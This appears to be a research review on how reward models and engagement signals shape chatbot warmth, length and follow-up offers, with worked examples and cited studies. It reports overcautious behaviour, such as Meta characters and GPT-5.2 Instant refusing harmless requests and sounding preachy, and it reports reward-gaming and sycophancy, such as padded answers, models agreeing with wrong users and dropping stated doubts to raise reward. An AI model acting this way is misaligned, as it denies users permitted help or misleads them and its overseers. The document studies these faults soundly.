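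The Stanford study in *Science* shows why a kind chatbot shouldn't simply take the user's side. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm the user's point of view. As described earlier, people who got such answers about a personal conflict became less willing to apologise. Advice that makes reconciliation less likely is especially harmful to someone who relies on a chatbot because they have few friends. A chatbot can acknowledge that an argument hurt and still ask what the other person might have meant.

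### Which uses, users and doses favour warmth

A warm tone is most justified when a person brings up feelings or has to persist at something difficult. It is less justified when they ask the chatbot to check a contract or solve an equation, because warmth adds little there and may reduce accuracy. Many messages mix the two. If a frightened user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the chatbot can acknowledge the fear in one sentence, and the rest of the answer should match what a calm user would get. A reviewer can test this with pairs of questions that differ only in the user's mood or stated belief. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

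A moderate amount of warmth seems to be enough. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, going from minimal to medium warmth produced two thirds of the total gain in how much people felt the chatbot shared their emotions. Further warmth produced no significant gain in how much they felt it understood them. The case for relationship-seeking in a general assistant is weak, since Kirk and colleagues found that it made the chatbot no more helpful and did not improve wellbeing. Users of a companion app may have chosen it, but the company then needs a long trial that measures its effects on their lives outside the app.

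Isolated people have the most to gain from a kind chatbot, and may also be the most easily harmed by one that seeks a relationship with them. A user's loneliness when they start using a chatbot is therefore a poor reason to withhold warmth. A rapid increase in use, or a user saying they have stopped talking to friends, is a better reason to act. Even then, the chatbot should change what it says about other people before it changes its tone, because suddenly turning cold could hurt someone who has come to rely on it.

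Reviewers have little evidence for several groups and settings. Kirk and colleagues studied adults for four weeks, so their results may not hold for teenagers or for people who have used a companion for years. The accuracy experiments used text, and *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) notes that no earlier work had tested the trade-off in speech, where a voice can convey warmth that the words don't. These experiments also used smaller or older models than most people now use.

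The largest gap is that neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues varied tone, agreement and relationship-seeking independently. A developer could do this by building eight versions of a chatbot, one for each combination of warm or neutral tone, honest or flattering content, and seeking a bond or not. Each user would keep one version for several months. The developer would measure, among other things, how often users accepted a wrong answer and how much time they spent with other people, which heart reactions don't measure.

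## Judging thoroughness

A thorough answer covers what the user needs to know or do, while padding only adds length. Both make answers longer, so developers can't tell from word count which one a chatbot has learned to produce. They can't rely on engagement labels to distinguish them either, since at Meta thumbs-up data favoured wordy answers while heart reactions left length almost unchanged.

Researchers have studied length more closely than other features linked to engagement, largely because it is easy to measure. A program can count the words in a million answers, but someone has to judge whether an answer is warm or sycophantic. For the same reason, length is often used as a proxy for thoroughness, which is much harder to measure.

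### Early findings

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning came just from longer answers. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preference data, covering general questions, technical questions and conversations. On the general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). The reward model's scores also rose, but when the team compared only answers of similar length, 2% of that rise remained. The figure was 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions.

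They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length, where L is a target length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the trained chatbots' answers with the untrained model's. On the general questions, the chatbot trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons, and the one trained with a real reward model won 58%. On conversations, they won 64% and 63%, respectively.

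Another result in the same experiment suggests that length was not all that mattered. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The chatbot trained on length did better with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a training constraint, which kept the chatbot close to its original way of writing, made it reach the target length with fuller descriptions instead of repetition. The length-only reward may therefore have worked partly because it led the chatbot to give more information.

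The judges may also have favoured long answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues addressed this problem in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges competing answers. Their length-controlled version estimates how often a chatbot would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. Padding then helps a chatbot's ranking less, but an answer that is longer because it is more complete can lose some credit too.

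People who rate answers may unconsciously associate longer answers with better or more comprehensive ones, according to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025). That association is often right, but it can be badly wrong. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models' incorrect solutions to maths problems were generally much longer than their correct ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

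A developer can test whether a reward model responds to length or to information by writing four versions of one answer. The first makes only the main point, briefly. The second adds padding. The third instead adds information missing from the first but stays concise, and the fourth contains both the information and the padding. The reward model is responding to length if the second scores well above the first, and to information if the third scores above an equally long version of the second.

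Writing these versions by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* that this can mislead, because the model tends to tidy up other things as well. In one test, they measured whether a reward model scored film reviews differently if they began with a vowel, which it shouldn't. They had added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Simply comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points.

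Their solution is to rewrite the text twice and ignore the original. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions had clean spelling, so the comparison between them gave the right answer, zero. For length, the calculation becomes:

effect of length = average of [score of the long rewrite − score of the short rewrite]

When Reber and colleagues applied this method to several leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from the way people measured it, since longer answers in ordinary data differ from shorter ones in many other ways.

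The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length, because a model tends to add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and drop them when asked to shorten it. The two rewrites may then differ in information, which the developer wanted to keep constant, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs to check.

### Current reward models

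In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied content and length in turn, using school maths problems because an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. For each problem they took a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. A reward model that recognises correct maths should score the correct one higher. They then had a language model rewrite the correct solution to be two to three times as long, with the same final answer, and compared it with the same incorrect solution.

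| Reward model | Correct answer scored higher, normal length | Correct answer scored higher, lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model scored 49.5% at normal length, about what guessing would give, so it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. It did well on the lengthened answers only because they were longer. The four newer models have the opposite fault. Their developers selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the models now often score a correct long answer below a wrong short one. A developer who adds a length penalty to offset reward models' known bias toward long answers may be correcting a fault that the reward model no longer has.

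Marking down a padded solution is reasonable unless the reduction is large enough to rank a wrong answer above it. Fein and colleagues kept the incorrect answer as the comparison for this reason. The lengthened solutions weren't pure padding, though, because the instruction asked for more explanation of each step, which a stuck student might want.

The same study also shows that longer answers can score higher without length being the cause. Skywork-Llama-8B gave higher scores to longer answers on a general benchmark (a correlation of 0.27), but in the maths test, making an answer longer lowered its chance of winning. The longer benchmark answers may have scored well because they contained more content, or because they responded to different kinds of question.

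Fein and colleagues removed much of the fault without retraining. They compared the reward models' internal numbers for long and short versions of the same solution, found the direction that separated them, and subtracted it. Kirk and colleagues' steering vectors use a similar idea. AllenAI-Llama-8B then scored the correct solution higher in 75.5% of the lengthened cases, up from 56.2%, and did as well as before at normal length. But when the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 candidate solutions, average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

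Maths questions have a correct answer to judge against, but many ordinary questions don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double-rewriting method to 100 queries from a public chatbot-comparison site and compared models' choices with people's. The models favoured the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across wordiness and the four other features tested, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases.

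One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to change length alone. The short answer lists improved cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and reduced stress as benefits of regular exercise. The long one repeats these points in more elaborate language, but it also mentions jogging, cycling and at least 30 minutes a day. A reader might prefer the long answer because it specifies how much to exercise.

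The result for vagueness is more useful for judging thoroughness. The researchers compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that touched on many points without saying much about any. The reward models conflicted with the human majority more than half the time. A reward model can score an answer highly for covering many points, so a developer should check what the user could do with each point as well as how many there are.

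Nie and colleagues took a simpler precaution when training Meta's AI characters. They removed pairs of answers that differed too much in length from the preference data, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to judge answers by their length. This avoids rewarding padding, but it also removes some pairs in which people chose the longer answer because it was more complete, so the reward model has fewer chances to learn when extra length is worthwhile.

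### What people do with longer answers

Raters and reward models compare answers side by side, while a user reads one answer and acts on it. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested how well people judge a single answer. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning questions, each with a ChatGPT answer that gave its reasoning and then a yes or no, and asked them whether each answer was correct. Seven answers were wrong because the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning intact.

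The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers split them into thirds by length. Their estimates, turned into the share of answers that people accepted, look like this:

| Length | Accepted when the answer was right | Accepted when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% |

With short answers, people accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones. Medium answers helped them catch errors, and long ones helped much less. Short answers may give readers too little to check, while long ones may make contradictions harder to spot. Even with medium answers, people caught only 54% of the errors, slightly more than the half they would have caught by guessing.

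The study is too small to establish an ideal length. Each question came with one answer of whatever length ChatGPT had produced, so the short, medium and long answers belonged to different questions. The seven wrong answers were spread over three length groups, leaving only two or three in each, so one unusually tricky question could produce much of the pattern. The margins of error also overlap. In addition, readers who followed the reasoning could catch the planted errors because the conclusion didn't match. In ordinary use, the mistake is often a false fact in an argument that looks sound, and more explanation might only make it more convincing.

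Friedman and colleagues cite an earlier study of note-taking with AI help by Xinyue Chen and others. Participants preferred more help because it took less effort, but they did better on a test after an intermediate amount.

Longer answers also take more time to read, which Friedman and colleagues didn't measure. People read about 240 words a minute, so the 137 words that Zhu and colleagues' training added to the average reply would take a careful reader about 34 seconds, or more than 11 minutes over 20 replies. Many people will skim instead and may miss the sentence that mattered. A developer can test for this by randomly giving users a short or a long answer containing the same warning, then asking them a question the next day that only the warning answers. If fewer people in the long group know the answer, the added text made the warning easier to miss.

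### Two answers about painkillers

Suppose an adult writes, "I'm taking paracetamol for a bad back. Can I take ibuprofen too?" The table lists the sentences of a short answer, a long one and a trimmed version of the long one.

| Sentence | Words | Mark | Short | Long | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain is very common, and it's good that you're checking first. | 12 | Padding | | ✓ | |
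| Yes, most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. | 9 | Needed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Keep to the dose on each packet. | 7 | Needed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ask a pharmacist first if you are pregnant, take other medicines, or have ever had a stomach ulcer, asthma, or heart, liver or kidney problems. | 25 | Needed | | ✓ | ✓ |
| If you catch a cold, check the label of any remedy, because many already contain paracetamol or ibuprofen. | 18 | Useful later | | ✓ | ✓ |
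| Both medicines are very popular, and each relieves pain in its own way. | 13 | Padding | | ✓ | |
| In summary, you can usually take the two together. | 9 | Padding | | ✓ | |

The user needs the sentence about the pharmacist because the chatbot doesn't know whether any of those conditions apply, and the user can't tell from "most adults" whether they are included. The sentence about cold remedies matters only if the user catches a cold, but it belongs in the answer because too much paracetamol can damage the liver, and offering to explain the point would take nearly as many words as stating it. The first sentence is padding here, though 12 words of sympathy could be worth including for a user who had written that they were frightened or in great pain.

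Suppose a reward model gives the short answer 2 points and each of the others 3 (the scores are invented), and a flat length penalty subtracts 4 points for every 100 words. A check for needed content instead compares each answer with a list a pharmacist wrote beforehand, and uses the amount of padding only to rank answers that cover the same items.

| | Short | Long | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 16 | 93 | 59 |
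| Score after the flat penalty | 1.36 | −0.72 | 0.64 |
| Needed points covered | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Words of padding | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Rank under the flat penalty | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank under the content check | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The flat penalty ranks the short answer, which lacks the warning, first. A smaller penalty would help in this case, because at 1 point per 100 words the trimmed answer wins. But suppose the reward model also gives the short answer an extra point when someone adds the 34 words of padding to it. The penalty must exceed 2.9 points per 100 words to cancel that point, and any penalty above 2.3 already ranks the short answer ahead of the trimmed one. With that reward model, no flat rate removes the padding and keeps the warning.

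*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) improves on a fixed per-word penalty by learning how reward varies with length, which many earlier methods assumed was linear. But a correction based only on length still deducts as much from an answer for a 25-word warning as for a 25-word summary.

If developers check answers against a list and reward every point, a chatbot can learn to mention every medical condition that might be relevant, however rare. The list should therefore contain only points that would change what a fair share of the people asking would do, and a point should count only if the answer states it correctly. The list also has to change with the conversation, so that a chatbot isn't rewarded for listing medical conditions after the user has said that a pharmacist already checked their medical history.

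### A flat penalty in training

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a flat penalty of this form. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest value, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The model also stated its answers more confidently, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Versions trained without the penalty kept their original accuracy, so the penalty caused the loss.

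One likely reason is that expressions of doubt take up words. In Fein and colleagues' tests, reward models also chose correct answers less often when they included an expression of uncertainty, by 22.6 percentage points on average. A chatbot trained to be brief can therefore shorten its answers and raise its reward by leaving out doubts. The training run used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, which had already scored longer answers lower in the maths test, so the penalty may have added to an existing bias against length. The chatbot had only 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less.

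Favouring short responses can also favour agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. Disagreeing usually requires giving reasons, which a flat length penalty discourages.

Developers can miss these effects if they measure length bias across all questions together. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now scored longer answers lower, and three of those had a stronger bias than before. Training and selection both compare answers to the same question, so reviewers should ask for the bias measured that way.

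### Settings for length

Developers offer a choice of answer length, which suggests that no single length suits everyone. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave companies building on the model a verbosity setting with low, medium and high values. Anthropic has offered Claude users a concise style and an explanatory one since 2024. Companies that build on a model pay for each token it writes, so they may choose short answers to save money rather than because users prefer them, but cost gives nobody a reason to choose longer ones.

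*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) argues for short answers by default, to save energy, and says that users who want more can ask. It acknowledges that the ideal length varies from person to person, and that this approach suits factual questions better than creative writing or important decisions that need an explanation. For a question such as the capital of a country, a user who wants more only has to send one more message.

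The painkiller question is different, because a user who gets the short answer can't tell that anything is missing. Someone with an old stomach ulcer won't ask for a warning they don't know exists. A length setting should therefore change only the explanation, examples and background, and keep the needed points. At the low setting, the painkiller answer would be just its three needed sentences, 41 words in total. At the high setting, it could also explain why ibuprofen can irritate the stomach.

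Requests to change an answer's length are better training data than the length itself. A user who replies "shorter, please" or asks what a term meant has given specific feedback on that answer. A developer can group these requests by type of question and set a different default length for each type. Requests for more detail will still undercount what short answers leave out, so someone has to check separately that answers include the needed points at each default length.

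## What is lost when a useful feature is penalised

A flat length penalty made a small chatbot briefer but less accurate, and penalising other features that correlate with engagement can do similar damage. A blanket penalty lowers the score of every response that has a feature, while a conditional penalty does so only where the feature fails a stated test of usefulness. Blanket penalties are easier to apply, since a program can count emojis or closing questions, but they also remove the feature from responses that need it. The developer has over-corrected if responses become worse for users than they were before the penalty.

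### Features that matter only in context

Researchers call a feature spurious when a model shouldn't judge a text by that feature alone. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argued that the term covers both irrelevant features and features that matter but aren't enough on their own. The director's name in a film review is irrelevant, because changing it leaves the review just as positive. The word "not" can't show by itself whether a review is positive, but deleting it can reverse the meaning.

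Two probabilities distinguish these cases. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing or replacing the feature changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it produces the label. A director's name is low on both. The word "not" has low sufficiency but high necessity, so even a perfect reader has to take it into account.

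Warmth can affect the quality of a chatbot's answer, much as the word "not" can affect whether a film review is positive, while the director's name does not. Suppose someone writes that their dog died this morning and asks whether the vet will take back unopened medicine. Removing "I'm sorry about your dog" would make a good answer worse, though the same sentence would add nothing to an answer about train times. A reward model that ignores sympathy would score the answer about the medicine the same with or without that sentence, so it couldn't favour the better version.

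Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model loses each kind of feature. Their models decided whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence often follows from one that shares most of its words, so a model can use shared words as a shortcut, but the words also affect the correct answer. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but "The teacher paid the doctor" does not. For comparison, they added an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks that appeared mostly with one label. They then deleted each feature step by step from the numbers the model uses to represent the text.

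Deleting the exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but deleting word overlap caused a large drop on the sentence pairs where overlap is misleading, which are the pairs that deletion was supposed to help. The model had needed information about overlap to detect when it was misleading.

Balancing the training data had limits too. A model trained only on sentence pairs with high overlap did badly on pairs with low overlap, even though the labels were balanced so that overlap didn't predict them. A developer who collects equal numbers of long and short winning answers may have the same problem, because long answers succeed and fail for different reasons from short ones.

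### Why removal can hurt even when the feature adds nothing

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) had already shown that removing a feature can do harm in an even simpler case, where the feature adds no information to the others. The harm comes from gaps in the training data. The paper's smallest example applies equally well to chatbot answers.

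Suppose an answer earns 2 points of quality for addressing the question and 2 more for including a needed warning, and each part takes one paragraph. The training data contain a single answer, which addresses the question without a warning and has a rating of 2. A reward model without length as an input gives 2 points for addressing the question and nothing for a warning, because the training data contain none. A reward model with length as an input can fit the same rating in many ways. Training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, which here gives 1 point for addressing the question and 1 point per paragraph.

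| Answer | True quality | Score without length | Score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Also includes the warning | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Adds a paragraph of padding instead | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The model that uses length as an input gives the warning half the credit it deserves, but it gives padding just as much. Removing length eliminates the credit for padding along with the only credit the warning received.

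The result changes if the training set also includes an answer with the warning, rated 4. The model without length then learns the correct value of both parts. The model with length gives a paragraph of padding 1.33 points, so removing length is a clear improvement. Before removing a feature, a developer should therefore check whether the reward model was trained on enough examples of what the feature stands in for, such as warnings.

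Khani and Liang saw a similar pattern in experiments. In one, they trained a small network on 1,000 celebrity photographs to recognise lipstick, with or without information about whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings data | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
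| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature made predictions more accurate for people whose earrings gave the wrong impression and less accurate for people whose earrings gave the right one. Average accuracy fell by only one point, although accuracy changed by 11 and 26 points in two of the groups. The average also fell slightly on the other two datasets, of handwritten digits and toxic comments, and on the digits the gap narrowed as the training data grew.

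Removing one feature can also make a model depend more on another. When the team removed hair colour from a model that used both hair colour and earrings, its accuracy on people who had the earrings but not the hair colour fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

The team partly remedied this by training a model with the feature, using it to label a large number of new examples, and then training a second model, without the feature, on those labels. On the photographs, the second model recovered most of the lost accuracy (83.2%) without using earrings at all. A developer could try the same with length, but the first reward model's bias toward padding might carry over into the labels.

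### What corrections have cost reward models

Correcting a bias in a reward model can also make the model less accurate. *RewardBench* is a set of answer pairs that tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), two earlier corrections for length often improved accuracy on pairs where length was misleading but lowered it on pairs where length was a good guide. The paper's own method, which adjusts individual units inside the model, improved accuracy on both groups when correcting for length. When used to correct a preference for certain paragraph formatting, it lowered accuracy on the pairs it was meant to help.

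Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, corrected a reward model for stylistic biases by changing the weights of its training examples. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style favours the wrong answer, while overall accuracy held steady, so accuracy probably fell on some questions where style favours the right answer. It also fell on one group of safety questions. The team traced that loss to a small class of training examples and confirmed the cause by experiment, so it may be possible to repair such a loss without giving up the correction.

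The strength of a correction matters as well as its target. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a reward model to make the following quantity large:

I(preference; question and answers) − λ · I(preference; bias)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The first term rewards the model for using the content of the answers, and the second discourages it from using a bias such as length. Li and colleagues describe λ, the strength of the correction, as a trade-off between these two aims. The trade-off is real for length, because people usually prefer more detailed answers, and those tend to be longer. In practice the method is stricter than the formula, because it limits how much information about length the model's internal numbers contain, even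 where length doesn't affect the score.

Fein and colleagues show how hard it can be to choose the strength of a correction. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence on the questions they could judge correctly. They then subtracted the internal direction associated with stated confidence, at different strengths. In the table, 1 means that the preferred confidence matched correctness perfectly, and 0 means that the two were unrelated.

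| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

At full strength, the correction doubled the useful signal in the first model but removed more than half of it in the other two. At one and a half times full strength, it removed nearly all of the signal in every model. A developer who used the first model's best setting on the third would have made the third much worse.

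Agreement with the user was harder to correct than length. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a suggestion from the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with the user 58% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and 99.6% of the time when it was right. Skywork-Qwen-8B distinguished the two cases better, at 24% and 96%. When the team tried to remove agreement, they couldn't reduce it for wrong users without also reducing it for right ones or causing some other loss. They didn't train a chatbot on the corrected scores, but one trained that way would probably learn to doubt users who are right. This is the closest evidence here that a penalty on sycophancy can make a model contrary.

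### Why tests of a correction can miss the damage

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by how it affects the true quality of the chatbot's answers and whether it changes the chatbot's other irrelevant habits.

| True quality | Other habits stay the same | Another habit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success, but with a new bias |
| Stays the same | No effect | One bias replaces another |
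| Gets worse | Over-correction | One bias replaces another, and answers suffer |

Here, both results in the bottom row count as over-correction, because users get worse answers in either case. The length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident belongs in the bottom-right cell.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably separate success, substitution and over-correction, even if the scorer knows the true quality of every answer. One reason is that training changes which answers the chatbot gives, so it may produce some that the test set doesn't contain.

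Training depends on the size of the differences between the scores a reward model gives to answers, while most tests of reward models measure only whether the answers are ranked in the right order. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the likelihood of one answer relative to another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in score and a larger β makes training change the chatbot less. With β at 1, a difference of 1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before training. A difference of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically, get the same test result, and produce very different chatbots.

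Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published correction methods and found that none came with the evidence needed to show it had worked. They recommend testing a correction on answers chosen or produced under the corrected scores, starting from at least two chatbots, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Developers should also report changes in warmth and follow-up suggestions.

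### Emojis the reward model couldn't see

A feature can also become more common after a developer removes it from the reward. At Meta, Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't earn reward directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues attribute the rise in emojis to the conversation history. A language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns, and many of the training conversations already contained emojis. The reward model may also have favoured cheerful wording, which often comes with emojis. Hiding emojis from the reward model wasn't enough to prevent the rise, but Nie and colleagues don't describe a comparison run with emojis also removed from the history, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed.

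A developer who didn't know this might respond to the rising emoji count with a stronger penalty. That could also discourage the cheerful wording some users like, while the chatbot kept copying emojis from the conversation history. Meta instead began cleaning the conversations used for training, and now tracks features such as length, formatting and emoji use at each stage. The same approach applies to follow-up suggestions, because if most earlier replies in the training conversations end with an offer, the chatbot may keep making offers whatever score the reward model gives them.

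### Over-correction in released chatbots

Meta also measured over-correction in its AI characters before and after their release. Nie and colleagues tracked false refusals, in which a character declines a harmless request. In internal conversations, the rate rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, which they attribute to over-cautious safety tuning, and was about 20% by version 15. In conversations with users, it fell from over 20% to under 5%. The share of responses with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. These rates measure defined faults, judged the same way for each version, so they show when the over-correction happened and how far later versions reversed it.

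The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it replaced the older models in ChatGPT. The company had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April. It described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable, with fewer unnecessary emojis and subtler follow-ups. In a test designed to draw out sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%.

Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold and asked for GPT-4o back. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. On 15 August the company said it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier, with small touches such as "Good question", because people had found it too formal. It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If so, the formality wasn't needed to keep sycophancy low, which fits the distinction between a warm tone and agreement. But OpenAI gave no figures with this claim and didn't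 say in the announcement whether either version helped users more.

The complaints are hard to interpret because several things changed at once in August. Among other changes, users lost the choice between models, usage limits tightened, and the system that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer had a fault on launch day. Some users had also grown attached to GPT-4o and would have objected to any replacement. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because free users couldn't choose it, but it suggests that the people who complained loudest weren't typical.

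People also complain more when a change is sudden. Users notice immediately when their chatbot suddenly becomes colder, but they may never notice it slowly becoming more flattering, and in the Stanford experiments on sycophancy people trusted flattering answers more. Complaints will therefore tend to exaggerate the harm of removing a feature compared with the harm of leaving a bad one in place.

Distress at losing a familiar chatbot is a real harm, but it doesn't show that the new version gives worse help. To test that, OpenAI could have randomly assigned users to the formal or the warmer GPT-5 and compared how many finished their tasks, how many accepted a wrong answer, and how they felt a few weeks later. The later check matters because people's ratings of warm and cold versions drew closer over the month of Kirk and colleagues' trial.

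GPT-5.2 Instant drew different complaints. In the March 2026 launch post for its successor, OpenAI said the model had refused safe questions, sounded preachy, and sometimes made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It gave "Stop. Take a breath." as an example of a phrase it had cut back. When asked about finding love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user that they weren't broken.

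The tone might come from training for users in distress that spread to everyone else, although the post doesn't give a cause. If so, rewarding the tone for all users was the same mistake as penalising it for all users. Comforting words suit a frightened user but can seem condescending to one who is only curious. The new model dropped the opening line, but its published answer still has a heading suggesting that the user might not be the problem, and it describes what they tend to want from a relationship. The post reports that factual errors fell by 9.6% to 26.8% across four tests but has no figures for tone, so the improvement in tone rests on the company's own account.

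### Offers in 1,000 answers

An invented example illustrates how much users can lose under a blanket penalty. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, and in 300 of them it could offer a useful next step. When it does, 60% of users accept, and each gains 1 unit. In the other 700 cases, 10% accept an offer out of curiosity, and each loses 0.3 units of time. Everyone who reads an offer, useful or not, loses 0.05 units.

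The developer can allow offers everywhere, penalise them all until they disappear, or penalise only those that a classifier labels useless. The classifier lets through 80% of the useful offers and 20% of the useless ones.

| | Offers everywhere | Blanket penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers shown | 1,000 | 0 | 380 |
| Gain from useful offers | 180 | 0 | 144 |
| Loss from curiosity | −21 | 0 | −4.2 |
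| Cost of reading | −50 | 0 | −19 |
| **Net benefit** | **109** | **0** | **120.8** |
| Net benefit if reading costs 0.2 | −41 | 0 | 63.8 |
| Replies to offers | 250 | 0 | 158 |

When offers take little time to read, the blanket penalty is the worst of the three options because it saves users 71 units of wasted time but takes away 180 units of benefit. The conditional penalty is only slightly better than leaving the offers alone, so a developer might reasonably decide the classifier isn't worth building.

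If the burden of reading an offer is 0.2 units, because the offers are long or the user is in a hurry, offers everywhere leave users worse off and the blanket penalty becomes an improvement. The conditional penalty is still far better than either. Offers everywhere stop being worthwhile once the reading burden exceeds about 0.16 units, whereas the classifier's offers stay worthwhile up to about 0.37. Making offers shorter may therefore help users as much as making fewer of them.

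The last row shows what a "user continued" label would record. By that measure, making offers everywhere always scores higher, with 250 replies (70 of them from curiosity) compared with 158, however much effort the offers take to read.

The classifier also has to be accurate enough. Suppose it lets through 80% of useful offers. At a reading burden of 0.05, it must let through fewer than 41% of the other offers to beat having no penalty. At a burden of 0.2, it must let through fewer than 60% of them to beat a blanket penalty. A developer can estimate these rates by having people label a few hundred answers.

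### When a blanket penalty is the better choice

Leaving a harmful feature in place can also hurt many people, even if it affects only a small share of users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, one extra person in 23 came to want a relationship-seeking chatbot more but like it less. If that rate is typical, a service with a million users would have roughly 43,000 such people. The trial was short, so the true figure could be quite different.

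A conditional penalty can fail to prevent harm of this kind when the harm is rare but serious. Suppose the feature is a line in which the chatbot says it missed the user, instead of an offer. The figures are the same as in the first version of the example, except that 7 of the 700 users who don't benefit are isolated people who come to depend on the chatbot and lose a further 100 units each. Showing the line to everyone now gives a net result of −591. The classifier wrongly shows it to 20% of the 700, including 1.4 of the isolated users on average, which lowers its result from 120.8 to −19.2. Both results are now worse than the blanket penalty's, which is 0.

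With these figures, the blanket penalty is better once the loss to each isolated user exceeds about 86 units. The real threshold may be lower, because isolated users may respond more warmly to such a line, which would make a classifier trained on users' responses more likely to label it as suitable for them. A developer could use a classifier that looks for signs of isolation, but must then decide how many of these users it may miss.

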